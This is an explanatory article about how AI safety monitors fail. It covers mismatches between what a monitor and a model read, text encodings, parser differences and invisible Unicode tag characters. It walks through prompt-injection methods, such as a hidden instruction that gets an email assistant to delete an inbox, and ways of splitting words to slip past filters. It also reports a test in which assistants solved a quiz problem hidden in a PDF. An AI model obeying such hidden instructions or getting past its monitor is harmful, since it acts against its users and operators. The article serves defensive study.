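# Malformed Input, Text Encoding and the Failure of AI Safety Monitors

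## How text reaches an AI model and its monitor

An AI monitor is a component that inspects an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and can record, flag or block them. Vendors often call their monitors guardrails. The monitored system is usually a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, which takes in text and produces text. Operators use monitors to catch, for example, a request for help with a weapon or an answer that gives such help.

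Research on monitors has mostly dealt with how accurately they classify text. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of monitors for language models, found that developers evaluate them mainly on how many attacks from a standard test set they catch. But a monitor that classifies text very accurately can still fail. The text it receives may differ from the text that reaches the model. It may crash on a message and give no answer, or return the right answer to a program that ignores it. Understanding these failures requires some knowledge of how computers store text and pass it between programs.

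### Characters, code points and bytes

Computers store text as numbers. The Unicode standard, which almost all current software uses, gives each character a number called its code point. People write code points as "U+" followed by the number in base 16, so the letter é is U+00E9. Version 18.0 of the standard contains 172,808 characters, according to the Unicode Consortium, which maintains it (*Announcing the Unicode Standard, Version 18.0*, 2026).

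A single emoji on the screen can be made of several code points. The Unicode Consortium's emoji specification builds the flag of Wales from seven: a black flag, five invisible letters spelling "gbwls" (Great Britain, Wales), and an end mark. The letters and the end mark are called tag characters. According to *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, a post by security engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, Unicode's designers originally meant these characters to mark the language of a text. Today they are used in a few flags.

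A phone that supports the sequence displays the red dragon. Software that doesn't support tags displays a plain black flag, though the other six code points are still in the data. Someone looking at the black flag can't tell that anything follows it.

The accented letter é has the opposite problem, since two different pieces of data look the same on screen. According to documentation from the software company Rogue Wave, é can be the single code point U+00E9, or a plain e (U+0065) followed by a separate accent (U+0301) drawn on top of it. The Unicode Consortium's Q&A page *Normalization* tells programmers always to treat such pairs as equal. The easiest way is to convert all text to one standard form before comparing it. A program that compares the code points without this step will treat the two versions of "café" as different words, so a filter that looks for a forbidden word with an accent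 will catch one version and miss the other.

To save text or send it over a network, a program has to turn code points into bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. The rule for doing this is called an encoding. The most common encoding is UTF-8, and Firestone, Ugare and colleagues (2025), in *UTF-8 Plumbing*, cite a count that found it on 98.5% of websites. UTF-8, which the Unicode Consortium describes in *UTF-8, UTF-16, UTF-32 & BOM*, uses one to four bytes for each code point. An unaccented English letter takes one byte and é takes two. Each of the seven code points in the Welsh flag emoji takes four, so the flag takes 28 bytes. Java and Windows use UTF-16, which represents each code point with one or two units of two bytes each.

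So the question of how long a piece of text is has several correct answers, and programming languages disagree about which to give. A guide to text encoding by cloudstreet-dev sets out what some of them count. Applied to the two examples, the counts come out like this:

| What the program counts | Language that counts this way | Flag of Wales | é as one code point | é as two code points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
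| Characters as a reader sees them | Swift | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Code points | Python | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| UTF-16 units | JavaScript | 14 | 1 | 2 |
| UTF-8 bytes | Go | 28 | 2 | 3 |

This matters when a program has a size limit. In a message full of emojis, the first 1,000 characters cover more text in Python than in JavaScript. If a monitor written in one language and a model service written in the other both cut the message off at 1,000 characters, they can cut it in different places.

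Some sequences of bytes break the rules of UTF-8 and represent no character. They are one kind of malformed input, which is data that breaks the rules of its format. The Unicode Consortium lets a program respond by signalling an error, filtering out the bad byte, or replacing it with a marker. Two programs can therefore both follow the standard and produce different text from the same bytes.

### The parser

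A message to a model goes inside a request, together with other values such as the model's name and the earlier turns of the conversation. Requests commonly use JSON, a text format in which each value has a name. A program called a parser unpacks the request into separate values. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017) is the standard for JSON.

JSON allows a sender to write any character as an escape, a short code made of ordinary letters, digits and a backslash, which the parser turns back into the character. Each code point in the Welsh flag emoji takes a twelve-character escape, so a request can carry the whole flag as 84 characters of plain, visible text. A monitor receives those 84 characters if it searches the raw request, and the flag if it works on the parser's output. Bray warns of a similar problem in more ordinary cases, where a program that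 compares strings without first converting the escapes may treat two equal strings as different.

Parsers also differ in how they handle duplicate names in a JSON object. The standard advises against giving two values the same name but does not forbid it. When a request contains such a duplicate, many parsers keep only the last value, others reject the request, and some return both values. Bray calls the behaviour of software that receives such an object "unpredictable". If a monitor runs as a separate service with its own parser, the same request could yield one message for the monitor and another for the model.

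### Tokens

Before text reaches the model, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are often parts of words, and replaces each token with a number from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *Back to Bytes* (Moryossef, Meister and colleagues, 2025) explains that each of these numbers picks out a row in a table that the model learned in training. Each row is a list of numbers, or vector, and the model receives these vectors rather than characters or bytes.

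The usual way to build a vocabulary is byte-pair encoding. *Pearl-Chat* (2026), which describes a model for the Luganda language, gives a compact account. The vocabulary starts with the 256 possible byte values and a few special markers. The training program then counts how often each pair of neighbouring symbols occurs in a large body of text *C* and picks the most frequent pair:

$$(x, y) = \underset{(u, v)}{\operatorname{arg\,max}}\ N(u, v)$$

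where *N*(*u*, *v*) is the number of times that *u* stands directly before *v* in *C*.

The program joins *x* and *y* into a new token, adds that token to the vocabulary, and counts again. *Pearl-Chat* stopped at 8,192 tokens. Frequent words end up as one or two tokens, while rare symbols stay in fragments. The Welsh flag emoji would take 28 tokens if the vocabulary had no joined tokens for the emoji's bytes.

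A token can start or end partway through a character. Firestone and colleagues show how one OpenAI tokenizer splits the opening of the *Rigveda*, a Sanskrit text. Nine code points become twelve tokens, and the first letter is split across two tokens, neither of which is a character by itself. They classify the tokenizers of OpenAI's models since GPT-2, of Qwen and of Llama 3 as byte-level, meaning that a token can be any sequence of bytes. Mistral and the first three generations of Gemma use whole characters where they can and single bytes for the rest. Both designs can represent any text, so an invisible character will normally still reach the model unless an earlier step removes it.

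Not all systems convert text to a standard form before splitting it into tokens. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) lists this conversion among the steps a system may take, while the tokenizer in *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) takes the text exactly as it arrives. The two spellings of é can become the same tokens with the first kind of tokenizer, but they stay different with the second. A monitor that is itself a language model has its own tokenizer, which may not match that of the model it monitors.

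Output goes through these steps in reverse. The model produces tokens one at a time, and the service converts them to bytes and then to characters, often while the model is still writing. Firestone and colleagues proved that converting tokens piece by piece can give different text from converting the whole reply at once, because a piece may end in the middle of a character. Several widely used programs for running models, including vLLM and SGLang, had this bug and printed garbled text until their developers worked around it. A monitor that reads a reply as it streams could have the same problem.

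A model receives the operator's instructions, the user's question, and any email or web page the system has fetched as one long sequence of tokens. Special markers show where each message starts and stops. Others can enclose a tool call, which is the model's request for outside software to do something, such as run a search or send an email. All these markers are in the same sequence as the text. Moryossef and colleagues use rarely needed control bytes as markers, and warn that if a document happens to contain those bytes, they will look like structure unless the application escapes them first.

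Even when every marker is in the right place, a model may follow an instruction it finds inside an email. In prompt injection, someone exploits this by placing instructions in content a model reads, to make it act against the wishes of its user or operator. AWS gives the example of an assistant in an email program. The user asks for a summary, one of the emails contains an instruction to delete the inbox, and the assistant does both. The user doesn't see the instruction because its author wrote it in tag characters.

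### Kinds of monitor

The simplest monitors are fixed rules, such as a list of forbidden words or a pattern that matches phone numbers. They take very little computing power to run, and anybody can check why a rule fired. Wang and colleagues point out that such rules do poorly against attacks nobody has written a pattern for. They also match text literally, so a rule written with one spelling of é can miss the other.

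A trained classifier instead learns to score new text from many examples with labels such as "harmful" and "harmless". OpenAI's moderation service works this way, and so does Prompt Guard, a small language model further trained for this task. Other monitors in this group rely on a statistic. A perplexity filter, for instance, uses a language model to measure how improbable a prompt is and rejects anything above a threshold. This catches attacks that append a string of gibberish to a request, but Wang and colleagues found it limited to attacks of that sort. Classifiers handle unfamiliar wording better than rules do, but they need training data and more computing power.

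In the last few years developers have increasingly used full language models as monitors. Llama Guard, an early one, decides whether a text is unsafe and names the category of harm. Newer designs reason before they answer. SelfDefend first summarises what the sender of a message is trying to get and then judges the summary, while GuardReasoner and X-Guard write out a chain of reasoning that ends in a decision. These monitors understand language best and can explain their decisions, but they need far more computation than the others. They also produce long answers, from which another program has to extract the decision.

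### Where the monitor sits

A monitor placed ahead of the model receives the prompt and can block a bad request before the operator has paid to run the model. The contents of that prompt depend on where the engineers attached the monitor. A monitor attached to the chat window receives only what the user typed. To also receive documents the system gathers, such as an email containing a hidden instruction, the monitor must be placed after the system has gathered them.

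A monitor placed after the model receives the reply, and some monitors also receive the prompt for context. This placement is useful because a disguised request can do harm only if it produces a harmful answer, and that answer may be plain to read even when the request was not. However, the monitor has to wait for the model to write something, which causes delay. Wang and colleagues also describe monitors that examine the model's internal activity while it runs. That activity comes from the tokens the model is processing, so these monitors can't have been given a different message from the one the model received. They usually require access to the model's inner workings, which customers of a commercial model seldom have.

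Wang and colleagues' scheme covers conversations, so it has no separate place for the last position, before an action. This position matters for agents, systems in which a model operates other software. The monitor receives a proposed tool call, which contains the name of the tool and the values the model would pass to it. In the email example, the reply to the user is a harmless summary, and a monitor that checks only replies would rightly let it pass. The request to delete the inbox is a separate output that goes to the email program, and the user may never see it.

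Any of the three kinds of monitor can run before the model, after it, or before an action. For example, a fixed rule that forbids deleting more than ten emails at once is a good check on an action. Nearly all monitors of the model's internal activity are classifiers or statistical tests.

### From verdict to action

The monitor's answer on one item is its verdict. Wang and colleagues write it as a function,

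$$\operatorname{Assess}(\mathcal{G}, X) \in \{\text{allow}, \text{block}\}$$

where 𝒢 is the monitor and *X* is the prompt, the reply or the model's internal activity. If the verdict is "block", the system replaces the reply with a refusal such as an apology that it can't help. An attack succeeds only if the monitor returns "allow" and the model also produces something harmful.

A monitor's verdict is data that another program has to act on. For example, an application sends a prompt to a classifier, which returns a score of 0.93, very likely in JSON. The application parses the response, compares the score with a preset threshold, perhaps 0.8, and shows a refusal if the score is higher. If the monitor reasons in prose, the application must also find the word "block" in several paragraphs of argument, some of which may discuss reasons to allow the prompt.

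A monitor can block or change a message only if engineers have set up the system to hold the message until the monitor has checked it. A monitor used this way is called a filter. Other monitors receive a copy while the original continues to its destination. They write to a log or alert a member of staff, who may look within a minute or days later, so even an accurate verdict comes too late for the user with the empty inbox. Operators can sometimes choose between blocking and recording in the monitor's settings. AWS, for example, notes that one feature of its monitoring product can "block (or detect)" the topics it finds. Operators have good reasons to only record, such as learning how often a new monitor raises false alarms before they let it block customers.

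This chain can break in three places. The first is reading, where the monitor may have the wrong part of the request, a different decoding of it, or a truncated version. The result is a reading mismatch, in which the monitor and the model interpret the same message differently.

The monitor may also fail to give a usable answer, because it crashes on the input, runs out of time, or returns something that the application can't parse. This is called a missing verdict. The function above has no value for it, so whoever writes the application must decide what happens next, or the result will depend on whatever the code happens to do. A missing verdict differs from a false allow, in which the monitor worked normally but was wrong.

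Monitoring can also fail after the monitor gives a correct answer, if nothing acts on that answer. The monitor returns "block", but the message goes through anyway because someone left the system in recording mode, the application looks for the verdict under a name that the monitor's developers changed in the last update, or the tool call ran before the monitor finished.

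## When the monitor and the model read different text

In the email example, an assistant deleted a user's inbox because one message contained an instruction in invisible characters. Suppose the operator adds a monitor that blocks any such instruction it finds, but the program that feeds the monitor strips out invisible characters first. The monitor receives a harmless email and correctly returns "allow" for that text. The model's copy still contains the invisible characters, so the model reads the instruction and deletes the inbox.

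This is a reading mismatch, and a better classifier wouldn't have helped.

### The condition

Let *m*(*x*) be what the monitor reads in a message *x*, and *r*(*x*) what the model acts on. In a reading mismatch, the two differ. For any text *t*, let *H*(*t*) be the set of things in *t* that break the operator's rules, as a careful person would list them from reading *t* at face value, without decoding anything. The check is sound only if

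$$H(r(x)) \subseteq H(m(x)) \quad \text{for every message } x$$

Under this condition, everything harmful in the model's version of the text must also appear in the monitor's version. The example fails this condition because *H*(*r*(*x*)) contains the instruction to delete the inbox, but *H*(*m*(*x*)) is empty.

The monitor's copy of the text doesn't have to be identical to the model's, as long as it isn't missing anything harmful. An extra space, for example, doesn't matter. A monitor with the right text can still misjudge it. If harmful text is missing from its copy, the monitor may still block the message, perhaps because the remaining text looks odd, but the operator can't count on that.

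It is hard to confirm that a monitor and a model read every message the same way, because ordinary traffic may never reveal a problem. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) compared parsers that handle AI tool calls and found no disagreement on ordinary inputs, but 43 of 55 pairs of deployed parsers read at least one specially built input differently.

### Three cases

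The monitor's copy may lose something that the model's copy keeps. This can happen because of a cleaning step, as in the example, because the monitor is attached to the chat window, or because of length limits. Many guard models take in only 512 tokens at a time, and *Prompt Overflow* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a guard checking a long message in short pieces can miss a meaning that the model recovers from the whole.

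In other messages, the monitor has the complete text, but in a form that hides its meaning. For example, a filter that searches raw JSON for the Welsh flag emoji will miss it if the JSON stores it as escape codes. Giving the filter more text would not help, because it has to undo any encoding that the model, or a program that processes the message before the model, will undo.

The last case is different because the monitor and the model read the same text, but a human reviewer sees something else. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025), a paper on a tool for finding hidden instructions in documents, collected real examples. Job applicants had put invisible text in their CVs telling any AI system to recommend hiring them, and some academic papers contained hidden requests for a positive review. A monitor that reads the document's text data receives these instructions but can't tell whether they were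 hidden, so it would also flag Murray's own paper, which quotes many such instructions openly.

This case requires a third reading, *v*(*x*), which is what a person sees on the screen. This reading matters most when the person is the safeguard. If an employee must approve each email before an assistant acts on it, the employee is in effect the monitor, so *m*(*x*) is *v*(*x*). Any text the employee can't see is missing from the monitor's copy.

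### Failures that look similar

A mismatch looks like a false allow. An engineer can often tell them apart afterwards by giving the monitor a plain-text version of what the model acted on. If the monitor now blocks the text, the original failure was a mismatch. If the monitor still allows the text, the fault is in its judgement.

The test also helps with a borderline case. Suppose a monitor trained mostly on English allows a request in Luganda, and the model receives exactly the same text. Because the characters match, this looks like a false allow. But if the monitor blocks an English translation of the request, it failed to interpret the Luganda, and the operator needs a monitor that can process Luganda or a translation step rather than a stricter threshold.

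Removing every mismatch between what the monitor and the model read would not prevent persuasion, though the monitor would at least have a fair chance of catching it. An email might state, in ordinary visible English, that the account's owner wants everything deleted, and the model might obey even though the monitor and the user have the same text. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) cites a distinction drawn by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre between prompt injection and those injection attacks where the software that executes a request can enforce a boundary between instructions and data. A database, for instance, can accept a command and its values separately, whereas a language model receives instructions and data in one sequence of tokens.

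A monitor that is down returns no verdict, so there is no reading to compare with the model's. Security researchers distinguished this kind of failure from misreading long before language models existed.

### The same problem in network security

A network intrusion detection system is a monitor that searches copies of network traffic for signs of attack. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, argued that this design has a basic flaw, because a packet's effect depends on how the receiving machine treats it, and the monitor, which is elsewhere on the network, can only predict that.

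One of their examples is a packet with a wrong checksum, a number used to detect transmission errors. Most operating systems discard such a packet, but some older ones might accept it, so the monitor would need information about how each machine behaves. That information isn't enough, because a machine that has run out of memory also discards good packets, and the monitor can't easily detect this.

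Ptacek and Newsham described two ways to exploit differences between the data a monitor accepts and the data the machine accepts. An attacker can hide an attack from the monitor by adding data that only the monitor accepts, or leave a gap in the monitor's copy by sending data that only the machine accepts. They tested four of the most popular products and found all of them vulnerable to both methods, and to a third kind of attack that crashes or overloads the monitor.

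An AI monitor has a similar prediction problem, but one that is often easier to solve. A company that runs both an application and its monitor can often give the monitor exactly the text that the application is about to send to the model, whereas the owner of a network monitor couldn't check what every machine had accepted.

### Programs that parse the same data differently

In 2009, the computer scientists Len Sassaman and Meredith Patterson began developing a general theory of such disagreements, which they called language-theoretic security. It treats the set of inputs that a program accepts as a language in the mathematical sense, and the parser as the component that decides whether an input belongs to that language. In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (2011), they and their colleagues credited Ptacek and Newsham with opening this line of research and drew from it the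 general principle that when one program turns data into bytes and another turns them back into data, security depends on the two performing equivalent computations.

They recommended giving the same input to two parsers and comparing the resulting structures. Any difference is a possible security hole. Sassaman, Patterson and Dan Kaminsky had used this method on the certificates that prove a website's identity, and found that the authority signing a certificate could read one site name in it while a browser read another.

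Such comparisons can find differences but can't always rule them out. For sufficiently complex formats, whether two grammars accept exactly the same inputs is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer correctly for every pair. The question is decidable for a simpler class, the deterministic context-free languages. Roughly, these are formats whose parts nest like brackets and which a program can read from left to right without guessing. *The Seven Turrets of Babel* (Momot, Bratus and colleagues, 2016), a catalogue of input-handling errors, advises designers to keep formats within that class.

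They name JSON as a format that can stay within it, yet JSON parsers handle duplicate names differently. Two parsers can accept exactly the same inputs and return different values, so the specification has to define what each accepted input means as well as keep the grammar simple. Momot and colleagues list an incomplete specification as an error in its own right.

*CBCL* (2026), which proposes a language for communication between AI agents, cites an argument by von Hippel and Miyazono that AI security is fundamentally a problem of this kind. They point to tool use and to software that parses a model's output. The argument is convincing for tool calls, which have a format that engineers can define and check. It is much less convincing for ordinary prose, because nobody can write a grammar of all the requests a language model will understand, so nobody can prove that a monitor understands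 the same ones.

### Tolerant parsing

Some of these disagreements come from a deliberate policy. The Internet Protocol specification of January 1980 advised programmers to make their software "conservative in its sending behavior, and liberal in its receiving behavior". This became known as Postel's principle, after the engineer Jon Postel. It was a way to keep the network running even if people interpreted the specification differently, a possibility mentioned in the sentence just before it.

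Sassaman and colleagues objected that being liberal about what software accepts improves compatibility but makes parsing less consistent. A tolerant program may infer what the sender of a faulty message meant, and two such programs can infer different things. Momot and colleagues give the example of PDF readers, which repair faulty files by design, so a separate checker can't distinguish dangerous faults from those the reader will quietly fix. They want software to be "definite" about what it accepts instead of liberal.

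*Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023), published as RFC 9413 by the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the technical design of the internet, keeps two parts of the principle. Software should survive bugs, its own and other people's, and it should withstand attacks. But the paper no longer considers it best practice in all cases to tolerate input that the specification didn't foresee. Tolerated errors become permanent, because new software has to cope with them to work at all. For example, some servers for encrypted web connections used to close the connection if the opening message ended with an empty field. These servers were so common that everyone else had to write software that avoided ending the message that way.

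Their alternative is to keep repairing both specifications and software, and to set precise rules for faulty input. Those rules can be lenient. The standard for BGP, the system networks use to share routes, originally required a router to reset the whole connection after one malformed update. Many operators ignored the rule and treated the affected route as withdrawn. A later standard adopted that practice and specified exactly what to do for each kind of error. Similarly, a monitor and a model service could both safely tolerate a damaged message, as long as they repair it in the same way.

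The publication record for Thomson and Schinazi shows that the document grew out of a draft named "postel-was-wrong". The Board's approval was broad but not unanimous, because some people doubted that the guidance applied so widely. Thomson and Schinazi limit it to software that its owners can update. Most AI services meet that condition, but they also receive text that the public has pasted in from many sources, and a service that refused every irregularity would turn away many harmless users.

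### A quiz with a sixth problem

*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes an experiment that is harder to classify. Howard made two PDF versions of an algebra quiz. Their printed pages showed the same five problems and optional challenge. But a PDF can hold text that software extracts and readers can't see, and in one version this text included a sixth problem, to solve *t*² − 11*t* + 24 = 0. Howard gave each file to two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, and asked for a complete worked answer sheet.

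With the ordinary file, both assistants solved the five problems and the challenge. With the altered file, they also solved the sixth problem correctly and noted that it was not part of the visible quiz. They didn't carry out other hidden requests in the file, such as one for a cryptographic signature. Howard ran each assistant once per file and had no control over how it processed the PDF, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often.

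A monitor that read the PDF's text would have had the same six problems as the assistants, so there would have been no reading mismatch between them. The person who read the page had five, which makes this the case in which only the human sees something different. A monitor that read a picture of the page would also have had five problems, which is a mismatch with the model's six. The condition would still hold, because a quadratic equation breaks no rule and *H*(*r*(*x*)) is empty. But a mismatch creates a way for harmful content to get past the monitor, even if the message contains none.

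Howard would probably call that too lenient, since hidden text had changed the work that the assistants did. An operator could prohibit this with a rule such as "do no work that the user could not see in the document". But the monitor would need both the data and the picture to tell whether a message breaks that rule, because it can't tell from a single text.

### Reading the picture instead of the data

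If a monitor reads only a picture of each message while the model reads the data, the monitor misses everything invisible, although seeing roughly what a human sees may help it detect messages that deceive people. Conversely, *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) notes that a detector limited to a file's embedded text may miss an instruction that appears only in an image.

Even from a picture, a program can read text that a person would overlook. Murray's text-recognition program could read nearly white letters on a white background, so Murray blurred low-contrast areas before running it.

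PhantomLint compares both readings. It searches the document's text for passages that resemble instructions to an AI system. For each one, it makes a picture of the smallest area of the page that contains the passage, runs text recognition on it, and removes the recognised words from the original passage. Any words left over were in the data but not visible. If they overlap with the suspicious wording, the tool reports a hidden instruction. It found the hidden text in all 26 of Murray's test documents, and its false alarm rate was about 0.09% in an evaluation on 3,402 documents.

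Thienpreecha and Subramanian's detector combines a PDF's extracted text with evidence from its structure, such as the position and colour of each piece of text. It correctly classified 95.9% of files in a test on 973 PDFs with hidden instructions and 973 matched harmless ones. Prompt Guard, which received only the extracted text, missed most of the hidden instructions. The researchers generated all the PDFs themselves and do not claim the detector would do as well on real documents.

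### One parser for both

The most direct way to meet the condition is to make *m*(*x*) and *r*(*x*) the same. A program parses the message once and gives the same result first to the monitor and then to the model or the tool. Because there is only one parser, nobody has to list all the ways two parsers might disagree.

Android had a series of bugs in the way phones installed apps. According to Momot and colleagues, one component verified the signature on an app's package and another installed the contents. The two components interpreted the package differently, so an attacker could install something other than what the phone had verified. The eventual fix included using the same parser for both steps.

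*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents. Its gate converts each proposed action to one standard form and checks that the agent has authority for that exact action before letting it run. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested several defences for tool calls against an attacker who knew how each one worked. Only the shared parse stopped every attack. Strict validation, comparing the output of two parsers, and parsing the call for the check but forwarding the original bytes all failed. When the monitor and the tool run on different machines, the researchers recommend that the monitor forward the version it approved, in a standard form and with a cryptographic seal.

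Sharing a parser ensures that the monitor and the model start from the same text, but the model may still extract meaning from it that the monitor misses. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues for going further and monitoring the model's internal activity, because external guards have no access to what happens inside the model.

The main objection to a shared parser is that both sides then share its faults. Some of those faults are harmless here. If the parser drops a paragraph, the monitor never checks it, but the model never acts on it either. Others are serious. If the parser misreads a payment of $100 as $1,000, the monitor checks a payment of $1,000, the tool makes it, and the log shows a match, but the customer has lost $900. A message that crashes the parser would also stop both the monitor and the application. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz left bugs in a shared parser out of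 their study because the two sides would still agree on the call, so their result is evidence only about agreement, not about whether the parser is right.

A second, independent parser would have returned $100, which could have exposed the wrong payment. In tests, comparing two parsers caught only the inputs that those two parsers read differently, so it is a poor substitute for a shared parse but still a useful warning. An operator can use one parse for both the decision and the action, and hold the message for review if a second parser or a picture of the page gives a different result.

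Many operators can't share a parser with the model, because it belongs to another company and they can't access its software. A more modest guarantee may suit them. *Approval Laundering* (2026), a study of approvals in AI coding tools, describes a proposal by Weng under which a system must show the user every security-relevant fact its analyser can reliably extract from an action. If the analyser can't classify an action, the system must mark it as uninspectable or high-risk. The guarantee depends on how well the analyser works, but it keeps actions the analyser can't read from passing as safe.

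## Invisible characters

The instruction to delete the inbox used tag characters, a small group of the code points that normally show nothing on screen. Most other invisible characters are in everyday use, and a lot of ordinary text would look wrong without them. A monitor therefore can't treat every invisible character as a sign of attack, though that policy would mostly work for tag characters.

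### What they do in ordinary text

According to the Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters*, a chapter of the Unicode Standard, layout controls don't appear on screen but affect where a line or word can break, which shape a letter takes, and which direction text runs. They are invisible because they are meant for the software that draws the text. Thai, for example, doesn't put spaces between words, so a writer can use a zero-width space to mark where a line may break.

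The zero-width joiner is an instruction to draw the characters on either side of it as one symbol. A woman emoji, a joiner and a rocket emoji make a female astronaut. A phone that doesn't support the combination shows a woman next to a rocket.

Most Persian letters connect to the next one, as in handwriting. Standard spelling keeps the prefix of the verb *mi-khāham* ("I want") visually apart from the rest, but without a space. Writers do this by typing a zero-width non-joiner after the prefix, which stops its last letter from connecting. With an ordinary space, software would treat the verb as two words and might split it across lines.

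The scripts of India and its neighbours use the same two characters, the joiner and the non-joiner, to control how consonants combine. In Hindi, two consonants in a row often merge into a single shape, and a non-joiner keeps them separate. In Sinhala, the "Sri" of Sri Lanka needs a joiner to display correctly.

Security Arsenal, a security company, says that joiners are legitimate in some Indic and Arabic-script text and that another invisible character appears at the start of UTF-8 files. A monitor for a service with Persian or Sinhala users will regularly receive harmless messages that contain invisible characters.

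### How tag characters came about

Tag characters were originally designed to mark the language of plain text. A program that reads text aloud has to pronounce "chat" differently in English and French, but plain text has no place to record which language is meant. Whistler and Adams (1999), in *Language Tagging in Unicode Plain Text*, proposed a set of invisible characters that could spell out a language label inside the text. Because these characters were separate from the ordinary alphabet, software could always distinguish a label from the content around it.

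Anyone who copied the text also copied the label. Whistler and Adams distinguished this from an "out-of-band" channel, which stores such information separately from the text. They also observed that people don't generally consider a tag's value part of the content. That assumption is reasonable for software designed to handle tags, but not for a language model.

Unicode adopted the characters in 2001, but the scheme never caught on. Whistler, Adams and colleagues (2010), in *Deprecating Unicode Language Tag Characters*, called it "an idea whose time never quite came". By then a message could state its language in a header, and formats such as XML could label individual passages. Whistler and colleagues thought the characters might have been "slightly risky" if software misinterpreted them, and expected that retiring them would improve security if it affected it at all.

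Unicode never removes a character, though, so the code points stayed. In 2015 the Unicode Consortium lifted the deprecation from most of them to allow other uses, and in 2017 it used them for the flags of England, Scotland and Wales. The Consortium still deprecates using them to label languages.

The use of invisible characters against AI systems became widely known on January 11, 2024, when the security researcher Riley Goodside posted a demonstration on Twitter. Two months later, the AI security company Robust Intelligence (2024) described the technique and warned that it could hide instructions from the user and potentially from monitoring. In August 2024, the researcher Johann Rehberger reported that invisible text could lead Microsoft's Copilot assistant to leak personal information. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) cites this finding.

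### Hidden instructions and split words

Attackers use invisible characters for two nearly opposite purposes. One is to hide text from people while a model reads it, as in the inbox example. The other is to get text past a filter so that people will read it. For instance, a spammer puts an invisible character in the middle of "funding". The recipient reads the word as usual, but a filter searching for "funding" misses it because the character splits the word in two.

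Splitting words is the older technique, and spammers did this with other invisible characters long before anyone tried it with tags. Ullrich (2025), who presents a daily security podcast for the SANS Internet Storm Center, discussed a case of invisible characters in the subject lines of phishing emails, fraudulent messages meant to obtain money or passwords. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that catalogues attack techniques, has an entry under *Obfuscated Files or Information* for invisible Unicode, covering both hiding data and changing how software interprets content.

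The difference matters to a defender because a check that works well against one of these can be useless against the other:

| Check | Hidden instruction | Split word |
|---|---|---|
| A person looks at the screen | Misses it | Reads the word normally |
| A program searches the data for forbidden wording | Misses it, unless the program first converts tag characters to ordinary letters | Misses it |
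| A program reads a picture of the message | Misses it | Finds the word |
| A rule looks for the invisible characters themselves | Finds them | Finds them |

Removing the characters also deals with both, as long as the model gets the cleaned copy too.

### Microsoft's phishing campaign

Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026), working on Microsoft's email security product, Defender for Office 365, wrote a rule to find emails that might contain hidden instructions for AI assistants. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* reports that they found split words instead. Security researchers call hiding text in invisible characters "ASCII smuggling". The tag characters duplicate ASCII, the old standard for English letters, digits and punctuation.

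The first version flagged any message with a tag character in it. It kept raising false alarms on a small set of legitimate emails, all of which contained the flag of England, Scotland or Wales, so the researchers excluded those three flags. Most of the remaining matches were also harmless, and came from email security gateways, mailbox providers, and researchers forwarding or testing messages with tag characters. These matches provided a background level, so a sudden rise would suggest an attack.

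The rule matched about 21,000 messages on Sunday, February 8, 2026, and more than 1.3 million the next day. In the first, most intense phase, weekday volumes ranged from 1 million to 2.37 million, peaking on February 26. By late March they had fallen by roughly 80%. The high-volume phase ended after May 15, although a small number of messages kept arriving until at least mid-June. The emails almost stopped every weekend, which Microsoft considers typical of scheduled bulk sending.

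About 96% of the matches came from sender domains with finance-themed names. On February 9 there were 148 of these domains, and the names of the twenty busiest were all made from the same 28 words, including "capital", "boost" and "rocket". The emails offered business loans and lines of credit. The senders used ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email marketing service that replaces links with its own tracking links. The emails therefore came from servers with a good reputation, and their links pointed to a well-known company.

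The researchers examined a sample of the messages and found no instructions to an AI system. The senders had put single tag characters inside financial words. This defeats a search for the exact word, but Microsoft considers the possible effect on trained classifiers more useful to the attacker. A tokenizer may turn "funding" into one familiar token. With an invisible character in the middle, it may instead produce "fun", one or more rare tokens, and "ding", a sequence that seldom or never appeared in the classifier's training data. If an earlier step removes the character, the classifier receives "funding" as usual.

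The tag characters apparently didn't work very well against Microsoft's own product. Layers that didn't depend on catching them flagged over 99% of the messages. These layers included checks on sender reputation, links and domains, and sender authentication, as well as trained spam classifiers. The product can also run text recognition on an image of an email, which recovers the words as the recipient would read them.

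That figure is good evidence for having several different checks, but weaker evidence about the effect of the characters themselves. Microsoft didn't publish a comparison with the same emails without tag characters, so the invisible characters may have completely defeated the text classifiers while sender reputation checks still caught the messages. The figure also covers only messages that the tag rule had already found. If the 1% miss rate was the same every day, up to 13,000 of the messages on February 9 got past the other layers.

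An AI monitor often has much less information than an email filter. A classifier in front of a chatbot may receive only the user's message, with no sending server, links or history of the sender. If invisible characters make it misread the text, there may be no other layer to make up for it. So Microsoft's 99% shouldn't reassure somebody who runs a single text classifier.

ActiveCampaign responded that it had tested the technique against its own moderation system. It said that messages with invisible characters got the same verdicts as the plain versions, and that heavy use of the characters was itself treated as suspicious. This suggests the company's text checks can handle split words. The test doesn't explain how millions of these emails left its servers, though a filter that gives both versions the same verdict can still allow both.

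The campaign also began before the senders used tag characters and continued after they stopped. Fortra, another security company, had documented it earlier, when the senders were using other methods. Anyone watching only the tag rule in late May would have thought the fraud was nearly over.

### Whether models follow hidden instructions

Microsoft's sample contained no hidden instructions, so it gives no evidence about how models respond to them. Graves tested this on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4. Both companies have since replaced these models, so the rates describe models from early 2026 and earlier.

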